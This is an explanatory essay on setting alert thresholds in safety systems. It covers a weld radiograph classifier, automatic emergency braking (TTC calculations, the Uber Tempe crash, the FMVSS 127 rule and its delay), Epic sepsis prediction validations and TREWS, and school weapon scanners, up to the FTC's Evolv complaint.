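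The figure of £5,107 is probably too high. The calculation assumes that all 100 radiographs show lack of penetration, but a real project would have to choose one policy for a mixture of welds. It also appears to vary the cost of a failure along with the error rates, although testing the classifier can't show whether a future failure will be a leak or a rupture. Holding the failure cost at its mean of £97,500 reduces the figure to about £3,300.

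The whole value of further testing comes from saved inspection fees, not from greater safety. Manual inspection is already the cheapest policy for lack of penetration, and the inspector never misses a defect, so testing could help only by showing that the classifier is reliable enough to replace him. If the inspector were fallible, better evidence about the classifier could also prevent failures, and the company would have to consider whether the cost of more tests was grossly disproportionate to the safety benefit before refusing to pay for them.

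Adequate testing would cost far more than £5,107. To be 95% confident that the classifier misses fewer than 1 in 270 welds that lack penetration, a company would need to test it on about 800 radiographs of such welds without a miss. Paying an inspector £350 to confirm the defect in each one would cost about £280,000. A single project could hardly justify that expense, but a developer that sells the classifier to many companies could spread it among them, provided their welds and radiographs resemble the ones in the test.

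## Automatic emergency braking in cars

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a trip that applies the brakes when a crash is about to happen and the driver hasn't braked hard enough or at all. It has only a second or two to act, so there is no time for further checks, whereas a company that doubts a weld can pay for another inspection. Someone can be injured if AEB acts too late and the car hits the vehicle or pedestrian ahead, or if it acts for no reason and the driver behind runs into the back of the car.

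### Time to collision

Designers often express the threshold as a time to collision (TTC), the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. A car 50 metres from a parked lorry and travelling towards it at 25 metres a second has a TTC of 2 seconds.

A car travelling at speed v with a deceleration of a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. Dividing this by v gives the lowest TTC at which braking can still prevent a crash with a stationary object:

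TTC = v / (2a).

Hard braking on a dry road slows a car at about 0.9 g, or 8.8 metres per second squared. From 62 mph, the car needs about 44 metres to stop, so it has to start braking at a time to collision (TTC) of about 1.6 seconds. The stop takes twice as long as that because the car's average speed while braking is half its initial speed.

Unlike braking time, the time needed to steer around a stopped car does not depend on speed. The driver has to move about 2 metres sideways, which takes √(2 × 2 / 4.9), or about 0.9 seconds, in a firm swerve at 0.5 g.

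| Speed | Distance needed to stop | TTC when braking must start | TTC when steering must start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 7 m | 0.6 s | 0.9 s |
| 50 mph | 28 m | 1.3 s | 0.9 s |
| 62 mph | 44 m | 1.6 s | 0.9 s |

At 25 mph, the car can still stop in time after the driver has lost the chance to steer away, so it can wait to brake until a crash is otherwise unavoidable. Above about 36 mph, it has to brake while the driver could still steer away. At 62 mph, it has to brake 0.7 seconds before an attentive driver runs out of room to steer, and the sensors facing the road can't detect whether the driver is attentive or asleep. If the car waits those 0.7 seconds, it hits the obstacle at about 41 mph.

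Whether early braking is worthwhile depends on how often drivers come within 1.6 seconds of a collision and then steer away. Suppose 99 out of 100 do, and a needless emergency stop causes a rear-end crash one time in 500. Braking at 1.6 seconds would cause about 0.2 rear-end crashes for every crash it prevents. If 9,999 out of 10,000 steer away, it would cause about 20 for every crash it prevents.

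TTC also assumes that both cars keep a constant speed. Two cars travelling 12 metres apart at 50 mph have an infinite TTC because the gap isn't closing. If the front car brakes at 0.5 g, the rear car has about 1.5 seconds to start braking at 0.9 g to avoid a collision. By then the TTC is only about 0.9 seconds, so a system has to account for the front car's deceleration as well as how fast the gap is closing.

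### The one-second delay in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report on the crash in 2019.

According to the NTSB, the car was travelling at about 44 mph when its sensors detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. Uber's designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The software identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

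The software then delayed braking for one second. Uber's engineers had designed it to do this because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds remained before impact. If full braking could no longer prevent a crash, the software was designed to slow the car gradually and sound an alert, rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. The operator had been looking at her phone, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

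Without the delay, braking at Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared would have slowed the car from 43 mph to about 15 mph by the time of impact, or 22 mph if the brakes took 0.2 seconds to respond. The car could not have stopped in time, because at a TTC of 1.2 seconds it was about 23 metres from the point of impact and needed about 26 metres to stop.

A delay can be safe if the designer subtracts it from the time available, as the sign detector's designers did with the time their 12 images took. At 43 mph, Uber's car had to start braking at a time to collision (TTC) of about 1.4 seconds, so a one-second delay was safe only if the software identified the hazard at a TTC of about 2.4 seconds or more.

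Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own AEB while its software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its AEB on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and criticised Uber's safety management. Uber removed the delay after the crash.

### What the US standard requires

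In May 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127). It requires automatic emergency braking (AEB) on new cars and on trucks weighing up to 10,000 pounds. Carmakers asked for changes, and NHTSA (2024) made a few clarifications but rejected most of their requests.

| Requirement | Vehicle ahead | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
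| AEB must operate | From 6 to 90 mph | From 6 to 45 mph |
| The car must avoid contact in track tests | Up to 62 mph | Up to about 40 mph, by day and in the dark |

In the fastest tests with a vehicle ahead, which reach 62 mph, a robot presses the brake pedal too weakly to prevent the crash, and AEB has to add the rest of the braking. In tests without this pedal braking, the top speed is 50 mph. The standard is therefore less demanding than one that required AEB to prevent a crash at 62 mph on its own, because a driver's braking is already some evidence of danger.

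The standard doesn't specify a TTC, so carmakers can choose when the car brakes, provided it doesn't touch the target. They can't install a switch whose only purpose is to turn AEB off, so a driver who dislikes the carmaker's choice has to accept it.

Two tests check for false alarms, both with the car travelling at 50 mph. In one, it drives over a steel plate like those that cover roadworks, and in the other it passes between two parked cars. AEB may brake slightly, but it must add less than 0.25 g to any braking by the driver. Braking at 0.25 g slows a car by about 5.5 mph in one second. NHTSA chose these scenarios because it believes they are the most common and because existing systems have had trouble with them.

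NHTSA explains its reasons for the rule in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*. In 2019, rear-end crashes involving light vehicles killed 1,798 people in the United States and injured 574,000. Crashes also killed 6,272 pedestrians that year, and 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. About 90% of new light vehicles built in 2022 already had AEB under a voluntary agreement, but the agreement covered only speeds up to 25 mph, and most deaths and injuries occur at higher speeds. NHTSA also doubted that the market would deliver pedestrian AEB as quickly, because it protects people outside the car.

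NHTSA expects the rule to save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year. It put the cost at $354 million a year and the net benefit over the vehicles' lifetimes at $5.82 billion to $7.26 billion, according to a Reuters report in Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*.

### Why no contact at all?

Volkswagen and Toyota asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h, or about 6 mph. They argued that this would reduce false alarms and that NHTSA already tolerated such contact, since AEB doesn't have to operate below that speed. NHTSA replied that a car moving slowly through a car park differs from one that has already started an emergency stop. At very low speeds, drivers have more time to react and sensors often work poorly in tight spaces.

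The agency's injury estimates also differ by who is hit. A pedestrian struck at 5 mph or less has a 75% chance of a minor injury and a 1% chance of a serious injury or worse. In a rear-end crash with a speed difference of 10 mph, the chance of a minor injury is about 22%. NHTSA calculated that allowing low-speed contact with pedestrians would lead each year to 2,192 more minor injuries, 31 more moderate ones, three more serious ones and one more death. It valued this harm at $179.1 million, or 4.9% of the benefit of pedestrian AEB. For crashes between vehicles, NHTSA says its low-speed data are too limited for a precise estimate.

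The concession would have done little to prevent early braking. A car that may hit the obstacle at 6 mph can start braking less than half a metre later than one that must stop completely, which is about a sixtieth of a second at 62 mph. The carmakers also asked for lower test speeds. Lowering the top test speed from 62 to 50 mph would let a car brake about 0.3 seconds later.

### The carmakers' case

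The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers in the United States, argues that at higher speeds a car has to predict and intervene earlier, and so brakes for crashes that would never have happened. Toyota points out that no system can predict what the driver ahead intends to do.

Volkswagen makes the same point about pedestrians, who may stop or change direction. At 37 mph, a car must start braking about 0.9 seconds before it would reach a pedestrian, who walks about 1.3 metres in that time. A pedestrian heading for the middle of the car's path is still about 0.4 metres outside it at that moment, and could stop before entering it.

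The Alliance also simulated a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstruction. The car had to respond within 0.35 seconds, faster than a human driver behind it could react. The stop would endanger that driver even if the pedestrian were real, though there would then be a good reason for it.

Carmakers also need a margin. According to the Alliance, tyres grip less well on a hot road than on a cold one, which can add 2.5 to 3 metres to the stopping distance. A car that brakes at the last possible moment for a cold road would hit the target at about 15 mph on a hot one. To avoid this, the car would have to brake about 0.1 seconds earlier. In NHTSA's research, the time to collision at which three vehicles started braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds. Allowing for both would raise the threshold at 62 mph from 1.6 seconds to about 1.8.

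Because of this variation, the carmakers wanted several attempts at each test, with a pass requiring, for example, five successful runs out of seven. NHTSA refused. The older brake standard allows repeated attempts because human test drivers don't press the pedal the same way each time, whereas in the AEB tests a robot presses the pedal or it isn't pressed. A five-out-of-seven rule would also be lenient. A car that hits the target in one run out of ten would pass 97% of the time, but would avoid contact in all seven runs only 48% of the time.

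### How NHTSA answered on needless braking

NHTSA called the carmakers' fears about needless braking largely speculative. The carmakers had shown what could happen after a needless stop, but not that the rule would make such stops more frequent. The agency said it had no data of its own to settle the question. It therefore assumed that needless braking would be as common under the rule as it already was, and it expected well-designed systems with better or redundant sensors to avoid it. It estimated the rule's benefits at 17 to 21 times the costs, so it thought extra rear-end crashes were unlikely to outweigh the benefits.

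The size of the expected benefit is a good argument for the rule, but the assumption that false alarms won't increase is weaker. Braking earlier causes more false alarms unless the car's detector improves enough to compensate, and in 2024 nobody had shown that detectors would improve that much across the whole range of cars. The carmakers hadn't shown the opposite either, although they are well placed to collect the data from their own vehicles.

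NHTSA also relies on its power to order recalls for needless braking. It argues that such braking occurs in too many situations for a fixed set of tests to cover, so investigators should judge each case on its facts. The Alliance considers this unfair because carmakers would have to recall cars for a side effect of meeting the standard. It compares needless braking to the injuries from early airbags, which NHTSA dealt with by changing the airbag standard. NHTSA answers that those airbags had to inflate with dangerous force to comply, whereas nothing in FMVSS 127 requires a car to brake for an obstacle that isn't there.

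A car has to pass dozens of tests for late braking before it goes on sale, but most kinds of needless braking are discovered only after drivers have experienced them.

### Evidence from the road

In May 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation into Freightliner Cascadia trucks that braked for no apparent reason. Schremmer (2023), in *NHTSA unveils automatic emergency braking proposal for light vehicles*, reports that the investigation covered about 250,000 trucks and began with 18 complaints. Some of the trucks had stopped in a traffic lane, though NHTSA reported no crashes. Land Line, a magazine for truck drivers, reports in *NHTSA* that the investigation was still open in November 2026. Truckers have told regulators that shadows from overpasses and guardrails on curves can also set off the brakes.

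FMVSS 127 doesn't cover these trucks because they are too heavy. The rate of needless braking can't be calculated from the 18 complaints, because many drivers never complain and nobody has reported how far the trucks had travelled. To be 95% confident that a car brakes needlessly less than once in 100,000 miles, a carmaker would need about 300,000 representative miles with no needless braking. The two track tests in the standard can't show that the rate is this low.

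The evidence on missed crashes is better. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, estimated in 2020 that AEB halves front-to-rear crashes. In 2022, it estimated that pedestrian AEB reduces pedestrian crashes by 25% to 27%. Both estimates predate the latest systems. In the institute's track tests at 43 mph, the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary car in every run rose from 10% for 2023 models to 56% for 2024 models.

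The results of NHTSA's own tests were less consistent. The best car it tested in 2023 avoided contact in every scenario except the one in which the vehicle ahead braked, where it hit that vehicle in three of five runs, at about 3 mph or less. The Alliance pointed out that fewer than half of the tested cars avoided the vehicle ahead in every run at 40 mph, and that no car always avoided the pedestrian target at 40 mph in the dark. NHTSA took the best car's results as proof that the technology exists, and the law lets it set standards that force carmakers to improve. But one car's results don't show that every model can comply by a given date.

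### The later deadline

The standard originally gave large carmakers until September 2029 to comply. The Alliance asked a federal appeals court to review it in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the following month while the new Trump administration reconsidered the rule. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the Department of Transportation told the court on 23 March 2026 that it was preparing to amend the rule and give carmakers two more years.

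NHTSA published that proposal on 24 November 2026. It would move the deadline to September 2031 for large carmakers and September 2032 for small ones, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. It would also keep the no-contact requirement, clarify the tolerances for test speeds, and add a procedure for checking that the system detects its own faults. The 2029 deadline still applies until NHTSA makes the change final.

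In 2024, NHTSA cited the rapid improvement of AEB as evidence that carmakers could meet the 2029 deadline. The agency now says that AEB "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

The Alliance welcomed the proposal but still wants substantial changes to the standard, saying that cars will otherwise brake unpredictably. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the extension "an unnecessary delay", as Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*. The group found the extension especially puzzling because the government is also speeding up the approval of self-driving cars, which depend on automatic braking.

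More time helps carmakers build better detectors, but a car at 62 mph still needs 1.6 seconds. NHTSA has asked the public for data on needless braking and the dangers of unexpected stops. Comments are due within 60 days of the proposal's publication in the Federal Register.

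## Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis develops over hours, so hospital software, unlike automatic braking, can alert a doctor or nurse and leave the decision to them.

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals have it. Early treatment with antibiotics and fluids saves lives, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, have many other causes. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in deaths. At that rate, if 10% of patients would die with immediate treatment, a three-hour delay would raise that to about 11.2%.

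Missed cases and false alarms can both harm patients. Missing a case may delay treatment, while a false alarm may lead to needless tests and antibiotics and take a nurse away from a sicker patient.

### From patient records to a score

More than half of US hospitals and health systems use records software from Epic Systems. In 2018, Epic released the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from their record. The first version multiplies items such as age, pulse, blood test results and medicines by fixed weights, adds the results and converts the total to a score from 0 to 100. Epic derived the weights from about 405,000 patient records at three health systems.

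The software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes and raises an alert when it reaches a threshold the hospital chooses. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8. The operations committee at the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.

### The Michigan validation

Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked it against Michigan's records. They studied 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019 and counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis. At the threshold of 6, the results were:

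| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but caught only 33% of sepsis cases. Of the 6,971 stays with an alert, 843 involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of about 12%, so staff would have to assess about eight patients for each case found. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* puts the number of patients at 15, but the counts in the table give eight, as does the university. If staff reassessed a patient every time the score exceeded 6, looking for sepsis within the next four hours, they would make 109 assessments per case.

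Many of these alerts would have given doctors no new information. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model caught, 660 received antibiotics no later than three hours after onset anyway, which the researchers counted as timely. The alerts were most likely to help the other 183, and the model flagged 38 patients for every one of those.

The researchers also measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. They found 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, so its model was trained to predict when clinicians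 would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss.

Epic objected to the threshold of 6. In Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company says 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, but doctors and nurses on the wards need a higher threshold with fewer false alarms. Epic also says each health system has to set its own thresholds, and that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

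Epic is right that the threshold should depend on who receives the alert. But raising the threshold can't help a model that already misses two thirds of cases, because the model would miss even more. EHRIntelligence describes an evaluation of thresholds from 8 to 10. False alarms fell, but the model could have identified only 13% to 20% of patients early enough before clinicians acted to be useful.

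### Alerts that come too late

A sepsis model can look accurate because it responds to what doctors have already done. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, a lactate test (lactate rises when tissues lack oxygen) or antibiotics. These orders go into the patient's record, and a model that uses the record may raise its risk score because of them. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), computer scientist Jenna Wiens says some of the data probably reflect clinicians' suspicion of sepsis.

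In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra, Wiens and colleagues (2024) tested sepsis prediction on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. They kept the threshold at 6 and changed only which scores they counted.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
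| Scores before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. The second row already excludes alerts that came after onset, but clinicians had ordered some test or treatment before onset in 85% of the stays with sepsis. Some of the drop may reflect how little data the record holds early in a stay, but whatever the cause, an alert can only speed up treatment that hasn't started.

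Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found a similar problem in two emergency departments in Houston. Over a whole hospital visit, 31% of the patients with alerts had sepsis, but half of the alerts for those patients came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero. Only 7.6% of all alerts preceded sepsis by up to six hours. Alerts may also have come late because they appeared only when somebody opened the patient's chart.

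Epic responded to the 2024 Michigan study by pointing to hospitals that had published better outcomes with the same model, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. In one such study, which Dutta and colleagues discuss, the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after the alerts began. But that study compared the periods before and after the alerts began, and it identified sepsis from billing codes. If staff became more aware of sepsis in the second period, they may have recorded more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if no additional patient survived.

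### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which uses many decision trees and which hospitals can retrain on their own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 visits at four US health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians ordered antibiotics, lactate tests or cultures, the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. This is good evidence that the new version depends less on doctors already suspecting sepsis.

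The alert system still produces many false alarms. At thresholds that catch 60% of cases, staff would assess between four and eight patients for each case found. If they responded to every alert and looked for sepsis in the next 12 hours, they would handle 21 to 35 alerts per case.

The 60% sensitivity also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded anyone who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the patients with sepsis. Counting them as misses would lower the sensitivity there to about 42%.

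Another difficulty is that the usual research definition, Sepsis-3, requires a clinician to have ordered a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, the alert may count as correct. An alert for a patient who does have sepsis counts as false if nobody treats the patient. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the new version went live, so alerts probably added few false cases to the record.

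Dutta and colleagues avoided that effect by hiding the model's scores from clinicians during 198,494 visits in 2024 at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. At a threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of cases and flagged 21% of visits, with a positive predictive value of 11.4%. The median warning time was 3.4 hours. Under two other common definitions of sepsis, the positive predictive value was 6.8% and 5.9%.

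Even 3.4 hours of warning may be too little. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. Respondents to a survey about sepsis are more likely to think of it than a busy doctor is, but the result suggests that onset is a poor deadline for an alert. Designers should measure warning time back from when treatment ought to start, much as engineers set a fuel tank's alarm level by measuring down from the trip level.

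### Weighing alerts with decision curve analysis

Neither the AUC nor the positive predictive value shows whether the cases an alert catches are worth its false alarms. Decision curve analysis puts both on one scale. It starts from pt, the risk of sepsis at which a clinician would act. By the expected-cost rule, acting at a risk of 10% means that a false alarm counts as one ninth of a true one. For n patients, with TP true alarms and FP false alarms,

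net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × pt/(1 − pt).

At Mass General Brigham, about 29 of every 1,000 visits involved sepsis, and the threshold of 9 would produce about 24 true alarms and 188 false ones. The table compares the net benefit per 1,000 visits with that of assessing every patient, on a scale where the net benefit of assessing nobody is always zero.

| Clinician would act at a risk of | Weight of a false alarm | Net benefit of the alert | Net benefit of assessing everyone |
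|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1/19 | 24 − 188/19 ≈ 14 | 29 − 971/19 ≈ −22 |
| 10% | 1/9 | 24 − 188/9 ≈ 3 | 29 − 971/9 ≈ −79 |
| 20% | 1/4 | 24 − 188/4 = −23 | 29 − 971/4 ≈ −214 |

For a clinician who would act on a 5% risk of sepsis, the alert is as good as one that finds 14 cases per 1,000 visits with no false alarms, but it is worse than no alert for a clinician who would act only at 20%. The net benefit reaches zero when the clinician's risk threshold (pt) equals the alert's positive predictive value, here 11.4%.

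To draw the full curve, analysts repeat the calculation for every plausible pt, each time counting alerts only for patients whose predicted risk is at least pt. This requires calibrated probabilities, but a score of 60 from Epic's model doesn't mean a 60% risk. Dutta and colleagues found that the model had a net benefit only at low values of pt, where false alarms are given little weight.

The same analysis can show that an alert is hardly needed. Among patients admitted to Mass General Brigham from its emergency departments, about 10% had sepsis. At a threshold of 18, the best-balanced for this group, the alert would raise about 70 true alarms and 287 false ones per 1,000 patients. With pt at 5%, the alert's net benefit is about 55, compared with about 53 for assessing all 1,000 patients, so a clinician willing to act at 5% might as well check everyone.

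pt reflects the judgement of whoever would act on the alert, or of the committee that sets their threshold. It also depends on the action. A nurse might spend five minutes with a patient whose risk is 3%, while a doctor might want a risk of 20% before prescribing antibiotics. This supports Epic's argument for giving different staff different thresholds. Patients bear the harm from both errors but usually have no say in the choice.

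The formula doesn't include timing, so someone has to decide which alerts count as true. With pt at 10%, the 2021 Michigan figures give a net benefit of about 4 per 1,000 stays if all 843 patients count. If only the 183 without timely antibiotics count, and alerts for the others are treated as false alarms, the net benefit is about −15. This test is harsh because an alert might have helped some of the other 660 patients get antibiotics sooner. Still, the choice of which alerts count as true can determine whether a hospital should use the model.

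### Why a copied threshold can fail

Wong, Currey and colleagues looked for the threshold that would catch 60% of cases at each of their four health systems.

| Health system | Share of visits with sepsis | Threshold that catches 60% | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
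| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

Michigan would catch far fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases if it used Emory's threshold of 37. Michigan's threshold of 14 would help Emory catch more cases but raise many more false alarms there. Sepsis is about equally common at both, so base rates don't explain this difference. Each system had retrained the model on its own records, so a score of 20 may mean something different at each.

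The patients also differ, because Michigan and Oregon contributed only large specialist hospitals, where patients tend to be sicker and stay longer. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that an earlier study of the first version at nine hospitals found that it performed worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. Elkan's correction for a new base rate can't solve this, because it assumes that patients without sepsis look the same everywhere, whereas a cancer patient without sepsis may look much more like a septic patient than a young person with a broken arm does.

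Patients' age alone can greatly change how often a threshold produces false alarms. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested the second version without local retraining at three hospitals around Boston. At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation, it flagged 0.8% of patients without sepsis who were under 34 and 32% of those over 69. A hospital serving a retirement town would therefore get many more false alarms at this threshold than one in a university town.

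Record-keeping also matters, because a laboratory that returns blood counts quickly gives the model better data in the first hour. The share of sepsis patients excluded for lack of a count ranged from 10% at Emory to 30% at Michigan.

The right threshold also depends on staffing. At a threshold of 9, Mass General Brigham would have had about 250 flagged patients a day across its nine hospitals. At ten minutes each, assessing them would take about 42 hours of work a day. A hospital with a dedicated sepsis team might manage its share, but one with the same patients and only two nurses on a night ward might not.

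Hospitals can correct for many of these differences by recalibrating the model locally. They run it without showing alerts to staff, compare its scores with their own patients' outcomes, and adjust the model or the threshold before turning the alerts on. Mass General Brigham matched the model's inputs to its own records and retrained the model on about 250,000 earlier visits. Dutta and colleagues found no drift during the test that followed, which lasted less than six months. Staff have to repeat the check after that, because the alerts may change when doctors order tests and antibiotics.

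### Alerts that staff ignore

Clinicians who get too many false or redundant alerts may stop responding to them, which is called alarm fatigue. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. It attributes this partly to the extra work of responding. Some doctors may already have been treating the patient, so an unacknowledged alert doesn't always mean the patient was neglected.

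When staff ignore alerts, fewer sepsis cases get a response than the model detects. If a model catches 60% of cases and staff respond to 13% of its alerts, whether true or false, only about 8% of cases get a response. If a higher threshold caught only 40% of cases but staff responded to half of the alerts, 20% of cases would get a response. A threshold chosen without accounting for ignored alerts may therefore be too low.

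Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a positive predictive value of 60% might reasonably balance alarm fatigue against better decisions. At Mass General Brigham, the second version's positive predictive value did not exceed 50% at any threshold.

Many hospitals mute repeat alerts for a few hours after the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this because it greatly reduced the number of alerts in their simulation, although it didn't make them more accurate. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the AUC for predicting sepsis in the next eight hours fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often trigger an early false alarm, which silences the alerts that would have come closer to onset. A hospital could let a sharp rise in the score override the mute, but it would have to test whether this brought back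 the false alarms.

Staff can also use the score without interrupting anyone. With four to eight patients flagged for each case of sepsis, Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest putting these patients on a watchlist or having a bedside nurse check them before involving a doctor.

### TREWS and the evidence of benefit

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed with advice from nurses and intensive-care doctors. The software learns patterns in a patient's data over time and accounts for other illnesses that can look like sepsis. At the clinicians' suggestion, it waits for a sign of organ dysfunction before it raises an alert, which reduces false alarms but shortens the warning time somewhat.

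Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS raised 31,591 alerts in 469,419 visits, about one per 15 visits. Its sensitivity was 82%. Clinicians recorded an assessment for 89% of the alerts, and for 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis for 38% of the alerts they assessed. This figure depends on clinicians' judgement, so it isn't directly comparable with the positive predictive values for Epic's model.

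A 2022 study examined 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients were less likely to die in hospital if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Among patients the system had also marked as high risk, the adjusted death rate was 4.5 percentage points lower with confirmation in that time (Medical Xpress, 2022).

The researchers did not randomly assign these patients to a fast or slow response. Clinicians may have confirmed the most obvious cases first, or responded faster on wards that had better staffing and gave better care in general. The researchers adjusted for how sick the patients were, but only using what was in the records. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so the study is evidence for responding quickly to alerts but not for having them. Several of the researchers had financial ties to Bayesian Health, a company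 that sells clinical AI.

The size of the effect is another reason for caution. Suppose 20% of the high-risk patients would have died after a slow response. If each hour of delay raises deaths by 4%, treatment would have to start about six and a half hours sooner to lower that to 15.5%. Faster antibiotics probably can't explain the whole difference, though prompt attention might have improved the patients' care in other ways.

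Randomised evidence is harder to find. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only three of its 11 studies measured what happened in care as well as accuracy. One was a single-centre trial in Thailand that randomly assigned groups of patients to a machine-learning alert or usual care. With the alert, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% without it.

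That is one more patient treated within the hour for every 12 with sepsis. If each of those extra patients got antibiotics an hour sooner, and 10% of patients would otherwise die, the 4% estimate implies that the death rate would fall to about 9.97%. A single hospital could not detect a change that small, so a trial to show that alerts save lives would need a very large number of patients, or an alert that speeds up treatment by much more than an hour.

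## Weapon detection in schools

A false sepsis alert may lead to a needless blood test, but a false gun alert at a school can lead armed police to hold a student at gunpoint over a harmless object such as a snack. Any student faces both this risk and the risk of being killed by a gunman whose weapon the system missed.

### Scanners and cameras

Evolv Express, a walk-through scanner placed at school entrances, uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of objects that people carry (Ferguson, 2024, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). According to Business Insider, when the scanner detects something suspicious, it takes a photo and marks the spot on it with a red box. An officer can then search the student, and nobody has to call the police unless the search turns up a weapon. Schools can adjust the scanner's sensitivity.

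Other schools use software that looks for guns in footage from ordinary security cameras. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes Omnilert's product, which the company says more than 600 schools use. Alerts that reach a set threshold go to Omnilert's staff, who review them before passing them to the school's security staff. School officials then decide whether to involve the police, though the system can also notify officers directly.

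A scanner checks everyone at the entrance, where staff can easily search them. Cameras cover much more of the site, but they can only detect a gun that is in view, and someone has to approach the student to confirm a detection.

### The Evolv case

In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Evolv of deceiving its customers and announced a settlement. Evolv had scanners in more than 800 schools. According to the FTC's complaint, Evolv had claimed that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items, raise fewer false alarms than metal detectors, and cut labour costs by 70%.

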